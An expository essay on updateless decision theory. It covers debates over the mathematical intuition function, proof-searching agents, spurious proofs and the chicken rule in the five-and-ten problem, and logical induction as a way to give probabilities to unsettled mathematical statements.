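Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and asks it to choose $10 or $20. He also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays the chosen amount only if the two answers match. A UDT1.1 agent always asks for $20. A UDT1 agent might have an M that assigns probability 1 to the other answer being $10. Asking for $10 then appears to be worth $10 and asking for $20 appears to be worth nothing, so the agent asks for $10 on both heads and tails. This M is binary. It is also accurate, since the agent gets the $10 it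 expected, and counterfactually accurate, since changing only one answer would have left the agent with nothing. McAllister's conditions therefore allow an M that gets the agent $10 as well as one that gets it $20.

In Counterfactual Mugging, counterfactual accuracy rules out the M that wins. Suppose Omega_Predict computes the agent's output perfectly without ever calling S. Interfering with S then doesn't change Omega_Predict's answer, so counterfactual accuracy requires q, the probability of the favourable prediction supposing the agent pays, to equal r, the probability supposing it refuses. The agent therefore refuses to pay, and gets 100 instead of 5,050. McAllister suspected that counterfactual accuracy would need replacing with something "far more subtle", and said he wouldn't be surprised by a game in which it excluded every winning agent.

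Dai asked whether the approach could deal with two agents who have different preferences but are otherwise identical. He gave these payoffs, with the first agent's listed first:

| | Second agent: C | Second agent: D |
|---|---|---|
| First agent: C | 0, 0 | 4, 5 |
| First agent: D | 5, 4 | 0, 0 |

Again the outputs must differ, and the conditions leave two possibilities. But the agents disagree about which is better, so an alphabetical rule determines who gets 5 and who gets 4. Dai also wanted the same reasoning to give the intuitive answer in the Prisoner's Dilemma. McAllister's conditions don't give that answer if we apply them to each agent separately. With the other agent's output held fixed, defecting always gives a higher payoff, so both defect.

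Nesov agreed that different agents are the hard case. Two copies of an agent share a past, so the agent can decide what both will do before it learns its number, but two players who were never the same agent have no shared past in which to decide.

### Choosing an algorithm instead

Nesov thought that a builder chooses the general algorithm M, but not its entries. "And you just pick the algorithm," he told McAllister. M works out the entries from the world program, and they change with M's resources. The builder can say what the numbers will be only to the extent that they can predict what such an algorithm must compute.

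On this view, a probability of 1 would mean that M had inferred the outcome, and Nesov couldn't see how M could do that from the description of Dai's game. When it is unclear how to infer what will happen, M should return a probability between 0 and 1.

McAllister restated this as a claim about an "ideal mathematical intuition". For a given game and a given amount of resources, the nature of mathematical inference under limited computation would determine a unique M. That M might or might not be binary in Dai's game, but nobody could settle the matter with an alphabetical rule. McAllister's conditions would be real progress only if he could show that the ideal intuition satisfies them.

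Nesov's answer was "More or less." He saw no point in insisting on a single ideal M, so there might be several acceptable algorithms, but he insisted that the criteria for choosing among them shouldn't be specific to one game. That requirement seems right, because someone who can adjust M separately for each problem can get any behaviour from any problem. Having to use one algorithm everywhere makes it possible to find out that the algorithm is wrong.

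McAllister then asked whether Nesov wanted a formal decision theory that would tell a builder which UDT1 agents to build. Nesov said not quite, because UDT is "a science problem" and not an engineering one. People can currently write down UDT agents that behave badly, and he took this as a sign that nobody yet understands what M is supposed to be. He expected that studying the setting would eventually show some of the old designs to be incorrect, and he accepted that a full solution might give builders guidelines for designing good agents.

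If the builder picks only the algorithm, the numbers can still vary in several ways, which are easy to run together:

| What changes | Example | What the difference means |
|---|---|---|
| The supposed output | In McAllister's original table, F has probability 1 supposing run 1 returns A and 0 supposing it returns B | The outputs have different consequences, which is what lets the agent choose between them |
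| The input | Supposing A leads to F on input 1 and to E on input 2 | The supposition is about a different run |
| The computing budget | M(1, A, F) might be 0.5 after a second and 0.9 after an hour | The algorithm has got further in analysing the same question |

If the algorithm is deterministic, its code, arguments and budget together determine every probability, so in a sense the builder fixes them all in advance. But the builder may have no quicter way to find a probability than to run the algorithm, just as someone may have to calculate a distant digit of pi to learn what it is. The builder can therefore fix the probabilities without knowing what they are or being able to choose them one by one.

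### Can a slight tilt settle the game?

Nesov suggested that an uncertain M could still solve Dai's game if it had just enough information to "tilt the balance one way a little bit". For example, if a1 is 0.51 and b1 is 0.50, the expected value in run 1 is 10.2 for A and 10 for B, so run 1 returns A.

Dai had already asked where such a difference would come from. He said that something in the algorithm must treat A and B differently, but he could find nothing in UDT1 that did. Nesov replied that the input "1" is different from the input "2". M's probabilities depend on what it can prove with finite resources, which depends on details of the implementation. The asymmetry could therefore be inside M, and a description of the rest of UDT wouldn't show it.

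He is right that two different inputs can lead to different numbers, but the copies win only if one run leans towards A and the other towards B. An M that slightly favours whichever letter comes first would break the tie in each run and still lose, because both runs would return A. If each run's lean were arbitrary and unrelated to the other's, the copies would win about half the time and average $10 between them, whereas UDT1.1 gets them $20 every time.

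More computation doesn't obviously help. Suppose a crude M starts with 0.5 for all four free numbers. Each run faces a tie and returns A, the first option alphabetically. If M has enough time to simulate that reasoning in the other run, it finds that the other run returns A, so the best output is B. Both runs do this, so both return B. With one more step, each run predicts that the other will return B, and both return A again. The answer changes with each added step, but two runs with the same computing time always return the same letter, so they never coordinate.

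But if run 2 has time for exactly one more step than run 1, it predicts run 1 correctly and they win. So a difference between the runs can be enough, as Nesov thought, but it has to be the right sort, and his account doesn't guarantee that. A better M might reliably find such a difference. The toy version shows only that being uncertain, or thinking for longer, isn't sufficient.

Nesov still expected the two copies to have a solution that didn't depend on deciding in advance. Each run would choose only its own output, using the possible strategies as assumptions when searching for proofs about how the whole game would end. He said he would describe it in more detail if it worked out.

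## Can the function be computed by searching for proofs?

The simplest working stand-in for the mathematical intuition function, M, is a program that searches, for each output, for a proof of a statement of the form "if I return this output, the world program returns utility u". It then returns the output with the highest u it has proved. Vladimir Slepnev (2010) described a version of this program in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, building on ideas from Nesov and Dai.

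Slepnev simplified the setting to one world program, world(), which takes no input, has no random steps and returns a utility instead of a whole execution history. It calls the agent, agent(), which has the source code of both programs.

### Newcomb's problem as a program

His example is Newcomb's problem. You face two boxes, one containing $1,000 and the other closed. You may take only the closed box or take both. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected you to leave the $1,000 behind, and has otherwise left the closed box empty. If output 1 means taking only the closed box and output 2 means taking both, the problem amounts to this:

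```
def world():
    closed = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
    if agent() == 1:
        return closed
    return closed + 1000
```

The first call to agent() is the prediction and the later one is the choice. The agent goes through all formal proofs up to a fixed length, in a system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. (Logicians can encode statements about programs as statements about numbers.) Two of the theorems it wants have short proofs:

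- If agent() returns 1, world() returns 1,000,000.
- If agent() returns 2, world() returns 1,000.

We can prove either one by replacing the calls with the number and doing the arithmetic, without using the agent's own source code. When the search ends, the agent takes the largest utility it found, 1,000,000, and returns 1.

An ordinary if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false. Since the agent doesn't return 2, "if agent() returns 2, world() returns 5,000,000" is also true. What stops the agent from proving it and taking both boxes?

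Suppose the agent found a proof of this statement. It would return 2, making the first half of the statement true, but world() would return 1,000, so the agent would have proved something false. If PA proves only true statements, the agent therefore can't find that proof. Whichever theorem has the highest utility comes true because the agent acts on it.

One of Slepnev's commenters extended the argument to the output the agent rejects. If the agent could prove two different utilities for output 2, say 1,000 and 0, returning 2 would imply a contradiction. A contradiction implies anything, so the agent could also prove a utility of 5,000,000 for output 2, which we have just excluded. So 1,000 is the only utility it can prove for output 2, provided the length limit allows these extra steps.

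Another reader wondered why the agent couldn't follow this reasoning itself, conclude that it will return 1, and then prove anything about returning 2. It can't because the reasoning assumes that PA is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Slepnev's point was that even an agent that knows its code perfectly and has plenty of time can't rule out the other output before it acts. In this sense, a deterministic program "could" do something that it won't do.

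The method only suits worlds where nothing about the agent matters except what it returns. Slepnev conceded that "all bets are off" if world() inspects the agent's source code or times its thinking, because world() could then penalise his particular program.

### How a program without arguments can depend on the agent

The agent doesn't need to search for proofs to handle the program above. A reader pointed out that it could run the program once with agent() replaced by 1 and once with it replaced by 2, then choose the number that gave the better result. Slepnev admitted that his method adds little when the calls to agent() are so easy to see.

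Proof search adds more in an example from Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010). He changes the first line so that the prediction comes from agent2(), a different program that always returns the same value as agent() but may look nothing like it. If the agent replaces only the visible call to itself, the contents of the closed box appear fixed. Taking both boxes seems to add $1,000 whatever the prediction was, so the agent takes both and gets $1,000 in total. If the agent can prove that agent2() and agent() return the same value, it gets the same two theorems as before and takes only the closed box.

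Nesov's title refers to world() having no arguments, so its code alone determines its output and the agent has no input to set. He also rewrote the problem as world3(action), which receives the agent's choice explicitly while agent2() still makes the prediction inside. The action argument is misleading because the prediction matters just as much, and changing the argument doesn't change the prediction. He recommended putting the agent's code back into the world program, discarding the record of where it was inserted, and making the agent work out every dependence for itself.

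Nesov argues that the agent can control something that is already determined. The agent usually can't infer what it will return, but it can make a statement such as "agent() returns 1" true by returning 1. Anything it has proved to follow from that statement then becomes true as well, including facts about the output of world(). This is the connection between S and S′ from Dai's original post, with a procedure for finding it.

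### The five-and-ten problem

Slepnev's argument relies on the agent finishing its search. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, considers an agent that stops as soon as it has one proof for each output. The agent can take $5 or $10, and the world program returns 5 or 10 accordingly. The agent may take the $5 even though it can read the entire world program.

If the agent can prove that it will take the $5, it can also prove that it won't take the $10. From this it can prove "if I take the $10, I get $0", which is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. If it finds this proof before a proof that taking the $10 yields $10, it compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5. A proof like the one about $0 is called a spurious proof, even though everything the agent proved is true.

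That seems to require the agent to know that it will take the $5 before it has any reason to. Löb's theorem removes the need for a prior reason. According to this theorem, if PA proves "if P is provable, then P", PA proves P. The condition sounds trivial, since surely whatever PA proves is true, but PA can't establish that about itself in general. It can do so only for those statements P that it proves anyway. Here P is "the agent takes the $5", and the argument goes as follows:

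1. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the $5.
2. PA then also proves that the agent doesn't take the $10, and therefore that taking the $10 yields 0.
3. The agent checks whether taking the $10 yields 0 before it checks any other amount, so it records 0 for the $10. It records 5 for the $5.
4. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the $5.

So if PA proves that the agent takes the $5, the agent takes the $5. PA can carry out this reasoning, which satisfies the condition of Löb's theorem. PA therefore proves outright that the agent takes the $5, and the agent does.

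Step 3 requires the agent to find a proof about the $0 before it finds the genuine proof, and PA has to be able to prove that it will. This makes it dangerous for an agent to know the order in which it would find proofs. Benson-Tilsen notes that the step can't always work, because otherwise the same argument would also prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

Slepnev's 2010 agent avoids the trap if its limit on proof length is high enough. Suppose it finds a spurious proof that taking the $10 yields 0, as well as the genuine proof that it yields 10. It can then prove that it won't take the $10, and from that, that taking the $10 yields a million. It would then take the $10 and make that last theorem false, so it can't have found the spurious proof. But if the limit allows a short spurious proof and excludes a longer genuine one, nothing rules out the spurious proof.

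### Doing whatever you can prove you won't do

Nesov found a fix in 2011, which he first stated as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Before comparing utilities, the agent looks for a proof that it won't return some particular output. If it finds one, it returns that output. This is usually called playing chicken with the universe.

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gave the rule its cleanest setting. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that always answers correctly whether a program will eventually stop. A program that searches for a proof of some statement stops only if there is a proof, so an agent with the oracle can find out whether any statement is provable, however long the proof. Slepnev's agent then does this:

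1. If the formal system proves that the agent doesn't return some output, return that output.
2. For each output, find a utility that the system proves would follow. If some output has none, give up.
3. Return the output with the highest utility.

In Newcomb's problem, the system proves that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000. Suppose it also proved that taking one box yields 42. The two results for one box would together prove that the agent doesn't take one box, and step 1 would then make the agent take it. The system would have proved a falsehood, so a sound system, which proves only true statements, can't prove that taking one box yields 42. Likewise, if the system proved a spurious value of 0 for taking the $10 as well as the genuine value of 10, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take the $10, and step 1 would make the agent take it.

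If the formal system is sound, the agent never uses the rule, but having the rule prevents the proofs from existing. The rule also gives Slepnev a definition of the best output, which he had lacked. The best output is the one that the formal system proves to be best, if there is one.

This approach requires a halting oracle, which no real program can implement. The rule also deliberately limits what the agent can know about itself, and Benson-Tilsen thought it unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is hard to extend to agents that use probabilities.

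Proof search also has difficulty with games involving other agents. It can handle two identical agents with identical payoffs, since each can prove that the other does the same thing. But to predict a proof-searching agent that isn't a copy, you usually have to show that it won't find a proof of a higher utility, which requires the consistency of its formal system. Step 2 may then find nothing for some output. Slepnev wrote in the comments that when the players' payoffs differ, "we have no foothold at all".

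### Can a better search order replace the rule?

Benson-Tilsen asked what an agent could achieve just by searching in a sensible order. His agent has a provability oracle and a list of possible payoffs for each action. It goes down each list and records the first payoff that PA proves for that action.

For each action, the agent records either the true payoff or the first one on the list. If it records a wrong payoff, PA must prove that the agent doesn't take that action. PA then proves every payoff for that action, so the agent stops at the first one it tries.

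With two actions and no ties, his result comes to this. The agent takes the worse action exactly when the first payoff it tries for the better action is lower than two numbers: the worse action's real payoff and the first payoff it tries for the worse action. Here are some lists for the choice between $5 and $10:

| First payoff tried for the $5 | First payoff tried for the $10 | The agent takes |
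|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 1 | $10 |
| 20 | 7 | $10 |
| 100 | 100 | $10 |

The top row is the failure described above. In the second row, by Löb's theorem, PA instead proves that the agent doesn't take the $5, so the agent records a spurious 0 for the $5 and takes the $10. This choice is right, but the reason for it is bad, and the agent would choose wrongly if the payoffs were swapped and the lists stayed the same.

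Someone who doesn't know the payoffs in advance can guarantee the best one only by putting a number at least as high as any possible payoff at the top of every list. If PA disproved an action, the agent would record that number for it and then take an action with that number recorded for it, which would make PA unsound. This amounts to the chicken rule, so no ordering makes the rule unnecessary for these simple agents. Benson-Tilsen later reached much the same conclusion without assuming a fixed search order, but that argument still covers only agents that consult an oracle and worlds that are easy to reason about.

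### Limits on proof length

Without an oracle, the agent needs a point at which to stop searching. Slepnev came to dislike the fixed limit in his 2010 algorithm as a "magic constant" that nobody could derive from the world program. In *A model of UDT without proof limits* (Slepnev 2012), the agent sets its own limit. It searches until it has a proof for every output, and notes the length L of the longest proof. Then it looks for proofs of length up to 10^L that it won't return some output. If it finds one, it returns that output. Otherwise it returns the best output from the first search.

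In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the agent finds a spurious proof that taking the $10 yields 0. The genuine proof that it yields 10 is short enough to fall well within the limit of 10^L. Together, the two proofs imply that the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent finds this disproof and responds by taking the $10, which makes the proved statement false. A sound system can't prove a false statement, so the agent never finds the spurious proof.

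This algorithm needs no oracle, but if L is only 100 symbols, the second search covers proofs of up to 10^100 symbols. A reader suggested searching up to L + 1 instead. Slepnev agreed that this should work in practice and said he had chosen a fast-growing limit partly for "psychological reassurance". Nesov preferred a wide margin, because it is hard to see why a proof of length L should count as more natural than a rival proof only ten symbols longer.

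The algorithm still fails when the spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the genuine one. Slepnev expected that someone could construct such a case, though he hadn't found one. His guarantee also depends on the world program's code, and may fail for a different program that returns the same value.

Spurious proofs are also a danger to agents with limited resources. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and processing speed.

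### True statements that give bad advice

A few days after proposing the self-set limit, Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, described an agent that receives a proof from a separate module. The agent checks the proof and, if it is valid and shows that some output is best, returns that output. The world pays 5 for output 1 and 10 for any other output.

Let X be the statement "returning 1 yields 5, and returning anything else yields at most 5". The module searches for a proof of X and passes it to the agent if it finds one. If X is provable, the module will find the proof, the agent will return 1, and the agent will get 5. Both halves of X are then true, the second only because the agent doesn't return anything else. So if X is provable, X is true. By Löb's theorem, X is provable, so the agent acts on a valid proof and gets 5 instead of 10.

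That module looks maliciously designed, but Slepnev thought one could build something like it by accident. Suppose the world program does a long calculation before it returns the 10. The genuine proof that 10 is better has to follow the calculation, but the spurious proof can ignore it. A module that tries to save time by starting with the outputs likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious proof first.

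An exchange under the 2010 post had made a similar point about probabilities. Suppose the world pays 1,000 for output 1 and 5 for output 2, and M assigns 99% to both "returning 1 yields 1" and "returning 2 yields 5". The agent therefore returns 2, which makes both statements true, the first only because the agent does not return 1. M would get an excellent score on a test of how often it assigns high probability to false statements, even though its probabilities led the agent to receive 995 less than it could have.

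*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case that counts against the idea that the genuine statement is the one with the shorter proof. In this case, output 2 yields 5, while output 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent returns 1 only if PA proves that returning 1 yields 10.

PA proves that output 1 is worth 0, although it should be worth 10 if PA is consistent, as nearly everyone believes. Suppose the agent returns 1. Then PA must have proved that returning 1 yields 10. PA can also verify that the agent returns 1, so it proves that the world pays 10, which implies that PA is consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so PA is inconsistent and the world pays 0.

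The agent therefore returns 2 and gets 5. This is worse than the earlier examples because PA can't prove that the agent won't return 1. Such a proof would show that some statement is unprovable in PA, and hence that PA is consistent. The chicken rule guards against proofs that begin by ruling out an output, but the misleading proof here doesn't begin that way.

All these failures come from using an ordinary if-then statement to express what would happen if the agent returned something else. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein discuss two ways to try to reason from logically impossible suppositions, one using proof search and the other using graphical models.

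### Certainty or silence

Suppose we ignore spurious proofs and treat a proof search as an M. If the search proves that an output yields utility u, it in effect gives probability 1 to that utility and 0 to every other. If it proves nothing, it gives no probabilities. It therefore never gives a probability between 0 and 1, and the limit on proof length determines whether the agent gets any probabilities.

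For example, let output A yield 1, and let output B yield 0 if the trillionth digit of pi is 7 and 10 otherwise. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would reasonably value B at about 9. A proof-searching agent whose limit is too short to determine the digit can prove what A yields but not what B yields, so under Slepnev's 2010 rule it returns A and gets 1. It may easily be able to prove that B yields either 0 or 10, but the rule doesn't use that result. With a long enough limit, the agent determines the digit and returns B unless the digit is 7.

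Counterfactual Mugging is difficult for a proof search for the same reason. Paying is worthwhile if it raises the probability of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point. A proof search can establish a difference of 1 or 0, but not 0.02. If Omega_Predict is too complicated to analyse within the limit, the agent has no basis for choosing. When asked what the agent should do if it finds no proofs, Slepnev suggested a random output, or zero.

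The search is too slow even for worlds much smaller than that. A commenter doubted that anyone could run it even on the few lines of Newcomb's problem, and Slepnev agreed that it was "completely impractical". He suggested that a more realistic agent might accept proofs from outside, such as by reading books on game theory. His later example shows why such an agent would have to be careful about who chooses the proofs.

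The proof searcher is still useful as a concrete program that found how a world depends on the program's output, including through copies that the world doesn't call by name. It also made the problem of spurious proofs precise enough to study. But as a general M, it lacks what Dai introduced M to provide, which is a degree of confidence in something the agent hasn't worked out.

### Counting the assumptions a proof needs

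Nesov suggested a way to get such degrees of confidence from the proof search. When the agent can't prove "if I return A, the world returns u", it may be able to prove "if X, and I return A, the world returns u", where X is an extra assumption it has no evidence for. For each output, the agent collects all the pairs of X and u it can find, divides each utility u by the length of its X, and adds up the results.

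Suppose the agent can prove that output A yields 100 given a 5-symbol assumption, and 40 given a 20-symbol assumption. Output A then scores 20 + 2 = 22. If output B yields 150 given a 10-symbol assumption, it scores 15, and the agent returns A. Shorter assumptions count for more, much as simpler hypotheses do in many accounts of scientific inference. (Since the weights don't sum to 1, an output can also score higher merely because the agent has found more proofs about it.)

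Slepnev soon pointed out that X could be "false", a very short assumption from which anything follows, including a utility of three billion for every output. The three symbols "0=1" are enough to add a billion to the score of any output the agent considers. Nesov accepted the objection but felt there must be a way around it.

One reader suggested logics in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. Another proposed taking the assumptions from the world program, so that if the program calls a routine fact(), the agent considers each value that fact() might return. This avoids assuming "false", but the agent then needs a probability for each value, which M was meant to supply. One objection to adding up only the assumptions that the agent has explored was that this treats all the others as having probability zero, and the result can be arbitrarily far from what a Bayesian would do.

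Nesov described a similar scheme when he discussed the coordination game with Dai. It counts the elementary assumptions a proof search needs. The count would have the same role as program length in the universal probability distribution, where each extra bit halves a program's weight. Any such scheme would need a rule for excluding assumptions that contradict each other or known facts, and Nesov did not give one.

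Nobody appears to have developed either version into a working algorithm. Researchers turned instead to assigning probabilities directly to mathematical statements, and Benson-Tilsen saw the trouble with proof-searching agents as one reason to do so. An agent that doesn't automatically know everything its beliefs imply might reason coherently about returning an output other than the one it will return.

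## How can probabilities be given to mathematical claims that have not been settled?

Suppose a mathematician has to guess whether a certain 100-digit number is prime. About one in 230 numbers of that size is prime. If this one ends in 7, the chance rises to about one in 92, because every prime that large ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9. The number is either prime or not, and a long enough calculation would show which, but the mathematician can give a sensible probability without that calculation and improve it with a little reasoning.

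A proof search can't return a probability like one in 92. Standard probability theory can't either, because it requires anyone certain of the axioms to immediately give every provable statement probability 1.

The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to them but together lose money whatever happens. *Logical Induction* cites the philosopher Ellery Eells on the weakness of this argument when the bets are about mathematics. A bookie who knows a logical fact that you don't can use it to take your money, so only someone who knows every logical fact is safe. For example, suppose you would pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a distant digit of pi is odd. A bookie who has calculated that the digit is even can sell you the ticket, knowing it is worthless.

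The statistician I. J. Good called estimates made under a time limit "dynamic probabilities". These estimates can't obey the standard axioms of probability, according to a passage quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research problems. The mathematical intuition function, M, must return such estimates, so telling good ones from bad requires some other criterion.

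### Coherence among the statements considered

In 2004 the philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed that a limited reasoner's probabilities need to be coherent only over the statements it has considered. Suppose you have considered the statements that a distant digit of pi is 0, that it is 1, and so on up to 9, and also the statement that it is odd. The probabilities of the ten digits must add up to 1, and the probability that the digit is odd must be the sum of those for 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The definition of pi determines the digit, but only through a long calculation whose steps you haven't considered, so you don't have to be certain of the answer. If you do the calculation, you have to give the right digit probability 1.

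This allows probabilities between 0 and 1 but doesn't determine which ones to assign. Giving each digit a probability of 0.10 is coherent, and so is giving 7 a probability of 0.30 and dividing the other 0.70 among the remaining nine digits. *Logical Induction* similarly objects that proposals by Ian Hacking (1967) and Paul Christiano (2014), which relax the rule about implications until someone has proved the implication, don't specify what the probabilities should be before then.

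### Probabilities over complete theories

Another approach begins with what a reasoner would believe after thinking forever. A complete theory is a consistent set of statements that settles every question in its language. If we assign a weight to each complete theory, the probability of a statement is the total weight of the theories that contain it.

Abram Demski described a prior of this kind in 2012. It generates a theory by drawing statements at random, with shorter ones more likely, and keeping each one that doesn't contradict those already kept. The probability of a statement is the chance that the finished theory contains it. No program can compute this exactly, because no program can always determine whether a set of statements leads to a contradiction. A program can keep a statement provisionally and drop it if a contradiction turns up, so its estimates approach the right values,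 but it can't determine how close they are.

Marcus Hutter and colleagues formalized a list of desired properties for such priors in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), and proved that some probabilities satisfy all of them. One property was that a reasoner who has seen every instance of a general claim confirmed should become certain of the claim. But as *Logical Induction* reports, Will Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that no computable process can even approximate beliefs that meet this condition, are coherent in a weak sense, and avoid certainty about anything unproved.

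*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) locates the same difficulty more precisely. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted accessible, ideally computable, probabilities over a language rich enough for science, which must include arithmetic. If every truth of arithmetic gets probability 1, every falsehood gets 0, so "has probability 1" means the same as "is true". A formula of arithmetic that defined these probabilities would therefore also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. Mercier and colleagues then weaken the requirement from truth to provability. Arithmetic can define some of the resulting probabilities, but no program can compute them.

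A perfect prior over the complete extensions of Peano arithmetic (PA) still wouldn't serve as M, because every such extension contains all of PA's theorems, so the prior would immediately give them all probability 1. The agent needs good probabilities before proofs are available, not just eventually. A reasoner that gave every statement probability 0 and changed it to 1 when a proof appeared would eventually be right about every theorem, but its probabilities would be useless until then.

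### A market in mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* gives a standard for the intermediate probabilities. It describes a stock market in which every mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The price of a share, between 0 and 1, is the reasoner's probability for the statement, and it can change every day.

The reasoner learns theorems gradually. On day n it might have all the theorems that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters. The list eventually includes every theorem, but a theorem whose shortest proof has a billion characters doesn't appear until day one billion, and before then the reasoner can assign it any probability.

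A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares at the reasoner's prices. It determines how many shares of each statement to trade each day, based on the prices up to and including that day's. Suppose shares of "1 + 1 = 2" are priced at 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. A trader that uses basic arithmetic could buy four shares of the first and sell three of the second. It could also sell one share of the third if its strategy treats 98 cents as too high.

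Only efficiently computable traders matter, meaning those whose computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. They have more time each day, but not enough for calculations whose running time grows exponentially with n.

We judge a trader by the value of its holdings in each world that is still plausible. Here, a world assigns "true" or "false" to every statement. It is plausible on day n if it makes every theorem proved by that day true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. Some plausible worlds contain contradictions that nobody has found yet. The trader exploits the market if the values of its holdings, across all days and the worlds plausible on each day, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

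Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. By day 110 it has 110 shares that cost $55 and are worth $110 in every plausible world, and its profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day.

A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever settle. Let A and B be two statements that PA can neither prove nor refute, although it can prove "A or B". A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten of B at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one of A and B is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

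The market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. This is weaker than the traditional requirement that no Dutch book be possible. A bookie who knows one more digit of pi can still win a bet, but no efficiently computable trader can win without limit while risking only a fixed amount.

### Why a digit of pi can't stay overpriced

A sequence of distant digits of pi shows what is wrong with giving 7 a probability of 0.30. The market has to price "this digit is 7" long before anyone can calculate the digit. Suppose that about a tenth of the digits are 7s and that no efficient method can pick out a group in which 7s are more or less common.

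If the market prices each statement at 0.30, a trader can profit by selling shares. It receives 30 cents per share and has to pay $1 on about one share in ten, so it gains about 20 cents per share on average.

The trader must also limit its possible loss, because it can lose 70 cents on a single sale and there may be a run of 7s. It can do this by risking only a tenth of its money on each sale and waiting for the digit before it sells again. Its money then grows by about 4.3% when the digit isn't 7 and shrinks by 10% when it is. After 100 digits with ten 7s, the trader has about 15 times what it started with. It exploits the market because it can never lose more than its original stake and its wealth has no upper limit.

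If the price stays below 0.10, a trader can buy instead. *Logical Induction* proves that the prices of such statements approach 0.10 in any logical inductor. The price of each particular statement later goes to 0 or 1, once the calculation has determined whether it is true.

The result depends on efficient traders being unable to predict the digits. If someone found a quick way to tell which distant digits were more likely to be 7, a trader could use it, and the prices would have to reflect it.

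### How the algorithm finds its prices

*Logical Induction* proves that a computable market satisfies the definition, and describes an algorithm for setting its prices.

The algorithm has to prevent infinitely many traders from exploiting the market, and each trader can respond to today's prices. This could make it impossible to set a price at all. For example, a statement could be true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that buys below 50 cents and sells at 50 cents or above would then profit at every price. The definition therefore requires strategies to be continuous, so that a tiny change in price causes only a tiny change in the trade. If a continuous trader buys at one price and sells at another, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

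Here is a simplified market with one statement, "this digit is 7", and two traders. At price p, one trader buys 0.40 − p shares and the other buys 0.10 − p, where a negative number means selling. Their purchases and sales cancel when

(0.40 − p) + (0.10 − p) = 0,

so the price is 0.25. The first trader buys 0.15 of a share from the second. But the share is worth only 0.10 on average, so over many digits the first trader loses money and can't afford to trade as much. When its trades have shrunk to a ninth of their original size, the price that balances the market is 0.13. The price approaches 0.10 as the first trader runs out of money.

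The real algorithm has three parts. The first keeps each trader within a budget, so that none can go on losing forever. The second combines the traders into a single "supertrader", including more of them each day. The supertrader exploits the market if any efficient trader does. The third works out what the supertrader would do at different prices and finds prices at which it can't gain, so no efficient trader can exploit the market either. For one statement, finding these prices is like solving the equation above. For many statements at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

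This fits with the impossibility results for priors. The prices on any one day are computable but not fully coherent. They approach coherent probabilities, which no program can compute exactly.

### What the prices are guaranteed to do

The other guarantees come from arguments like the one about pi: if the market lacked the property, some trader could exploit it.

Each statement's price approaches a limit. If it kept falling below 0.40 and rising above 0.60, a trader could gain at least 20 cents each time by buying low and selling high. The limits obey the laws of probability, with every theorem at 1 and every refutable statement at 0. A statement that PA neither proves nor refutes has a limit strictly between 0 and 1.

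A more useful guarantee for M is that prices can become accurate before proofs are found. Suppose a slow program returns 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but PA can't prove this in general. PA can prove it for any particular input n by running the program to the end, but that may take an enormous number of days. A logical inductor's day-n price for "on input n, the program returns 0, 1 or 2" still approaches 1 as n increases. The statements are easy to write down and keep turning out to be true, so a trader could exploit a market that kept pricing them well below 1.

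The prices also come to respect relations between statements. In this example, the prices of "it returns 0", "it returns 1" and "it returns 2" approach a total of 1, even while they don't show which statement is right. If an error message from a helper program always means that the main program returns 0, the price of "it returns 0" becomes at least as high as the price of "the helper gives an error message". World programs contain many such relations, and M needs them to give probabilities to whole lists of histories.

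A world program may contain the agent, and therefore the market that the agent consults. This could allow paradoxical statements, such as one that is true exactly if its price on day n is below 0.80. If there is one such statement for each day n, its day-n price approaches 0.80 as n grows, and gets so close that no efficient trader can tell which side of 0.80 it will fall on. A logical inductor's prices for statements about its own current prices also become accurate.

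Today's price also approaches the market's current estimate of the price on a later day. If that estimate were 0.90 for tomorrow and a statement sold for 0.60 today, a trader could profit by buying it now. So more computation can change a price a great deal, but in the long run an efficient trader can't predict the direction of the change.

### Getting M from the prices

To get M(X, Y, E) for UDT1, we can write the supposed output and the list of histories as mathematical statements and calculate a conditional probability from their prices on day n:

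M(X, Y, E) = price of "S returns Y on X, and the histories are E" ÷ price of "S returns Y on X".

For UDT1.1, the supposition is "S implements the policy f". *Logical Induction* defines conditional probability by the same division, with a cap at 1.

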